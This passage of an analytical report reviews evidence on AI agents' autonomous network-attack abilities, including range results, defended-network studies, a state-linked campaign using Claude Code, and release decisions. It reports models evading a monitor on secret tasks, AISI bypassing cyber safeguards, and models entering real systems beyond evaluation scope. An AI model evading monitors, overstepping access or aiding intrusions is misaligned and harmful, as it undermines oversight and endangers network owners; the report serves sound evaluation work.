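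A ceiling of 55% also leaves out the weaker defenses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list results for 20 combinations of network, defender model and strategy, apparently with one run each. The attacker captured no flags in ten of them and more than 55% of the flags in nine. Protecting a single machine on the large MHBench network achieved little, because the attacker could use any of nine other web servers with the same flaw. This is hard to see from the study's measure of defensive success, which counts every flag the attacker missed as a success for the defender. Even a defender that changed nothing scored 33%.

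The ten complete defenses may be less impressive than they look. On the large MHBench network, the defenders that protected every machine did so by blocking traffic until all the servers were unreachable, which would also shut out employees and customers. The article *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) quotes Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's NCSC, raising a similar concern that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

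Both zeros on the two-organization network came from runs much shorter than the 48 hours the undefended attack had taken. In an undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, the attacker had captured only three machines. The alias2-mini defender did little to cause its zero, since it put firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out. The zero in the Opus 4.6 run is easier to credit to the defender, which detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later.

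The defenders had other advantages. They knew the network's layout and had administrator passwords, and on the two professional exercises they started 30 minutes before the attacker. Real security teams know their own networks too, but rarely know when an attack is about to begin. The attacker was also unusually easy to notice. It was told to work quietly, but it set off 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before the Opus defender detected it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that their study probably overestimates how well defenders detect attacks.

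With one run per condition, chance could explain much of the variation. A single failure is compatible with any success rate up to 97.5%; the same method gives an upper limit of 31% after ten failures. The study is better evidence that active defense can stop a capable agent than evidence of how often it would.

### A Windows network with endpoint protection

Some defenses work without anyone watching, such as endpoint protection, the security software that runs on each computer. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an isolated laboratory network of real Windows machines with this protection. Canada's National Research Council did the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

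The agents attempted two attacks, one with nine steps and a more complicated one with ten, in three modes. In the first, an expert gave the agent the list of steps. In the second, the agent received background information and wrote its own plan. In the third, it received only the objective and basic facts about its starting point. A language model then judged whether each step had worked.

| How the agent got its plan | Best result, nine-step attack | Best result, ten-step attack |
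|---|---|---|
| From an expert | 9 of 9 steps | 6 of 10 steps |
| Wrote its own, with background information | 19 of 20 tasks | 8 of 20 tasks |
| Worked fully autonomously | 16 of 20 tasks | 10 of 20 tasks |

The last two rows count tasks that the agents set for themselves, so their percentages can't be compared with the first row or with each other. The fully autonomous agent that completed 16 tasks never reached the file it was supposed to read. Opus 4.5, which completed 19, failed to find the administrator password its plan called for, but got in another way and read the file.

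With the expert's plan, three of the five models completed the nine-step attack in 17 to 33 minutes. The first step was to turn off the endpoint protection, and at least one agent needed four attempts to do it. An administrator was already logged in on the machine the agent controlled, which probably made the step easier. The software therefore delayed these agents but did not stop them. This is little evidence of how the agents would perform against protection that an intruder cannot switch off.

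The published scores are the best of several runs, so they overstate how reliably the agents performed. But they probably understate what newer models with a larger budget could do, since all the models date from 2025 and even the longest run used only about 1.25 million tokens, one-eightieth of AISI's limit on The Last Ones. Mamun and colleagues did not measure how often a security team would have noticed the attacks, but they point out that the agents left traces of the kind that standard security tools look for.

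### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Of AISI's published tests, Zero Energy appears to come closest to a defended company network. Constantin reports that the range follows many recommended security practices. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, so strong fixed defenses and the absence of a planted path are not always enough to stop the best models. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching, so the perfect score does not show how often the model would have escaped detection.

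Evidence from systems that people use is harder to get. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) argues that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how models perform in the real world. An early exception was a test of ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' review of earlier work, ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human participants in a penetration test, an authorized search for weaknesses, on a university network of 8,000 machines.

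AISI has also tested models on a copy of the cloud platform its own researchers use, in a two-week exercise described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy held no real data and was separate from the live platform, but it had the same detection systems and the same flaws. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

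An autonomous agent and a security researcher working with a model both found a flaw that AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could chain five separate steps to get into other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

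A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to take on other credentials. In the earlier calculation, the chance of being caught was apparently close to zero with the basic system and well above zero with the advanced one. The exercise did not test whether staff would have reacted to the alerts in time.

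The case study shows that a model can find a multi-step attack on a system that nobody weakened on purpose, so low scores on artificial ranges are not a reason to assume that real systems are safe. It is less useful for estimating how often such attacks would succeed, because an outsider would first have to obtain a researcher's access and AISI does not report how many attempts failed. Many of the problems that models rated "high" or "critical" after only reading the source code turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit.

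### Evidence from real attacks

The best-known attack carried out largely by AI still depended on people. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

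People made some of the key decisions, so this was not end-to-end success as AISI measures it. But an attacker has no reason to withhold help from the agent, so a test that forbids human help can understate the danger. The case also involved a defender that ranges leave out, the model's provider. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately would not face that risk.

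Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also entered real systems, without anyone intending it, during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. The undefended company network in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues was compromised in a similar way, through default and reused passwords rather than a software vulnerability. A test range with a planted weak password may therefore be more realistic than it seems.

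In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. Martin notes that by late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is some evidence that high range scores do not quickly translate into real intrusions, but it is weak because victims may not notice or report an attack, or know that AI was involved. The evidence also predates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

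## How government institutes and developers read the same results

When Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, AISI and Anthropic drew almost the same conclusion, that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help. AISI uses such results to advise the government and the people who defend networks. Anthropic uses them to help decide who may use a model, though it has based those decisions mainly on other tests.

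### Which ranges the developers report

The system card, or safety document, that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview includes range results from outside partners. They tested an early snapshot of the model on two ranges whose descriptions match The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Anthropic did not run the ranges itself, and its own cyber tests were narrower, covering capture-the-flag tasks, known flaws in open-source software and exploits for the Firefox browser.

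Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June, includes a statement by AISI on three ranges. The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, matching the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and did not finish Cooling Tower. The third range, Doing Life, was new and resembles The Last Ones, but adds some basic defenses, including antivirus software on every machine and cryptographic signatures that stop an intruder from altering network traffic. No model that AISI had tested by then had got past step 21 of its 23 steps. Mythos 5 reached step 21 more consistently than the others, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

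Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, from September, presents four tests of finding and exploiting software flaws and no range results.

OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress. In each one, the model must plan an attack, exploit weaknesses of the kind found in real systems and chain the exploits together. OpenAI counts a range as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

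Developers' scores are hard to compare because each developer uses different cyber ranges. Irregular's CyScenarioBench is an exception, since several developers have used it in versions that Irregular considers comparable. It resembles a cyber range and counts only runs that complete the whole task.

| Developer | Model | Runs completed on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
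| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 0% |

The two zeros don't show how far the models got, and they say nothing about Google's or Meta's newer models.

### Whether a success is a lower bound or an overstatement

Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview results as a lower bound, because the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit. AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, vulnerable company systems, but would not extend that conclusion to well-defended ones.

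These statements are compatible. A model that finishes a run can do at least that much on that network under those conditions, but it may not succeed on a network with defenders. Anthropic's system card also limits its claim to networks with weak security and slow responses to an attack.

Institutes and developers differ more over what a failure means. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview's failure on the industrial range limited how large an improvement the model could represent. AISI concluded less from the same failure because the model got stuck in the IT sections. AISI's caution looks better in hindsight, since a newer checkpoint finished the range within weeks, though that checkpoint was probably also more capable.

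AISI was equally careful with Mythos 5, drawing no strong conclusion about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. Mythos 5 completed two of Cooling Tower's industrial milestones but none of the other five.

AISI interpreted Doing Life more generously, as further evidence that models can follow a planted path through a small network with basic protections, even though no model had reached the end. Reaching step 21 of 23 is evidence of skill. But if every model stops at or before that step, the last two steps may contain the main obstacle, and the step count would then overstate how close the models are to finishing.

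### Whether one finished run is enough

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from one finished run that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview after three finished runs. To compare Kimi K3 with other models, the two institutes used its average progress and its results at writing exploits, and rated it "significantly below" the leading US models.

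OpenAI's rule also measures ability rather than reliability. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing a range within 16 attempts, and one that succeeds 30% of the time has a 99.7% chance. The rule detects rare successes well but barely distinguishes these two models. It would also miss most of the progress from occasional to consistent success.

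CyScenarioBench's score, by contrast, rises with reliability, but it usually can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a hundred runs from one that never succeeds. A reader who saw only the share of completed runs might therefore dismiss a risk that repeated attempts would make serious. With only OpenAI's kind of score, the reader might overestimate how dependable a model is.

An evaluator can report results under both rules from the same set of runs, as AISI does when it publishes the number of successes out of ten. Neither the institutes nor the developers present the rules as competing ways to measure the same thing.

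### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios, it expected other companies to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. About three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks.

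The forecast looked wrong partly because some of the first comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Other early comparisons used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score, which hid the gap between them.

AISI's later results support the same conclusion. In June it judged Mythos 5 to be about as good as Mythos Preview and better than GPT-5.5 on its expert-level tasks. Ten runs per model on The Last Ones are too few to tell whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is better.

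To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a single index.

| Model | Estimated lead over the trend since early 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 7 months | 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months | 1 to 5 months |

Both models appeared in April, so the gap between them was equivalent to roughly four months of progress at the earlier pace. That is less than the six months at the low end of Anthropic's forecast, but the intervals are too wide to show that the forecast was wrong.

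The index partly depends on the evidence it might be used to check. AISI's ranges are among the tests on which Mythos Preview improved most, and Epoch AI scored them by the average share of steps completed, so the index has the same problems as partial credit. It also leaves out the three completed runs on Cooling Tower because AISI had not published an average for that range, so it may understate the improvement.

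A result above the trend does not by itself show that a faster trend has begun. AISI left that question open in May, and Epoch AI's estimate does not settle it. Anthropic's index of general ability also began rising faster at Mythos Preview, but the size of the change depended on the choice of data and method. Later evidence is mixed. Mythos 5 brought little improvement on AISI's cyber tests two months later, which fits an isolated jump, but the solutions to Zero Energy came well before AISI expected them, which fits a faster trend.

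#### The case against alarm

The best argument that people overreacted to Mythos Preview concerns its ability to find software flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had reportedly already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

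After the model's release, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same funding.

Epoch AI largely accepts this argument. It concludes that it is unclear how much models have improved in practice at finding flaws, and that the improvement may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. It disagrees about writing exploits, where it considers the improvement large. The argument also has little bearing on the ranges, because neither curl nor AISLE tested whether a model could carry an attack through a network.

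Other skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave less restricted access only to vetted defenders. The lack of a catastrophe may mean that the safeguards worked, or that few attackers tried.

### Which results lead to safeguards or restricted release

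Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. The two models had nearly equal scores on The Last Ones when the developers made these decisions, so the range score can't explain the difference.

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix exists yet, in major operating systems and web browsers. It also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic therefore based the decision on its judgment of the model, not on the model crossing a threshold.

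The ability that worried Anthropic is also separate from what The Last Ones measures. Kimi K3 finished the range once, but it never managed to run code of its choice when tested on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. A model can therefore finish a 32-step chain without being good at the hardest kind of exploit, and a threshold based on exploits alone would miss such a model.

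#### Anthropic's two tiers

For cyberattacks, Anthropic sorts its models into two tiers under a separate compliance framework.

| Tier | What a model can do | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known attack methods, but large operations still depend on people | Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 2 | Carry out operations entirely by itself, develop novel offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access | Neither model |

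Mythos 5 finished The Last Ones without human help, but even a perfect score on this range would leave most of the Tier 2 definition untested. The range has only about 20 machines, and its designers planted known kinds of weakness, so finishing it does not show that a model can run a large operation or invent new methods. The range also does not test whether an agent can keep its access while defenders try to remove it.

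The word "novel" is open to interpretation. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 but that it had yet to see novel offensive capability. Five months earlier, it had reported that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn many of them into working exploits. The two statements are consistent if "novel" means a new type of attack rather than a new example of a familiar one. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made a similar distinction when it compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaws. However, a previously unknown flaw of a familiar type can be just as useful to an attacker trying to break into a network.

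#### Safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic added safeguards to its public models even though it placed them in Tier 1. Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is the public version. If a request to Fable 5 looks like a cyberattack, it is rerouted to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a test of writing exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

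Fable 5 was released to the public only two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The newer model was at least as capable, but the protection around it had changed.

It is still uncertain how strong that protection is. Anthropic described breaking its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. AISI found a way around them for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to take several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. AISI stressed that its results were preliminary and that the time it took did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

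#### What restriction can achieve

AISI's posts on its ranges recommend security updates, access controls and better logging, but do not name a score at which a developer should restrict a model. The White House took a more direct part in at least one case, urging Anthropic not to give more organizations access to Mythos Preview, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

Restricting a model gives only temporary protection. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer monitor every user or withdraw the model. AISI regards the gap as a chance for defenders to prepare, but it warned that its estimate was not a prediction of when open models would match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished The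 Last Ones about three and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, though much less reliably.

### Inferring low risk from limited ability

Developers also use test results to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm. Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning in its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions. It claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harmful work without being noticed.

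Mythos 5.1 made that claim harder to defend because it was Anthropic's first model to do better than Mythos Preview on tests of hidden activity. In one test, it completed a secret task undetected in up to 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview, which faced an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not much weaker, partly because it had also improved its monitoring.

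Low scores on ranges are a weak basis for this kind of reassurance. Arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability requires an upper limit on what it can do, and most range results establish only a lower limit. Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower looked like an upper limit until a newer checkpoint finished the range. Such an argument also stops holding as models improve, so a developer that relies on it needs better safeguards in place before that happens.

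In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had discovered oversights late in testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. The model had also reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and staff opinions. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in response to disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, though it still thought its arguments probably supported "very low".

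### Access and incentives

AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Anthropic gave it early checkpoints of Mythos 5, let it choose its own tests, and published AISI's findings in the system card. AISI also has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, but it also has a reason to show the government that its warnings matter. Its published caveats show no obvious bias in either direction.

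CAISI works under similar agreements. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it will test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new name, its official duties also include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and helping ensure US dominance of international standards. A center with that mission might be tempted to play down Chinese models or exaggerate the threat from them.

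CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows no sign of playing down the Chinese model's abilities. It rates the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on its narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The American rating was slightly more favorable to the model than AISI's, probably because the institutes used different tests.

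Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to present themselves as both capable and responsible. A dramatic warning can advertise a model's abilities, and a finding of low risk makes the model easier to sell. OpenAI also designs, runs and scores its own 15 ranges. Outside tests such as AISI's are a partial check on both companies, but they cover only the versions of a model that the developer chooses to share.
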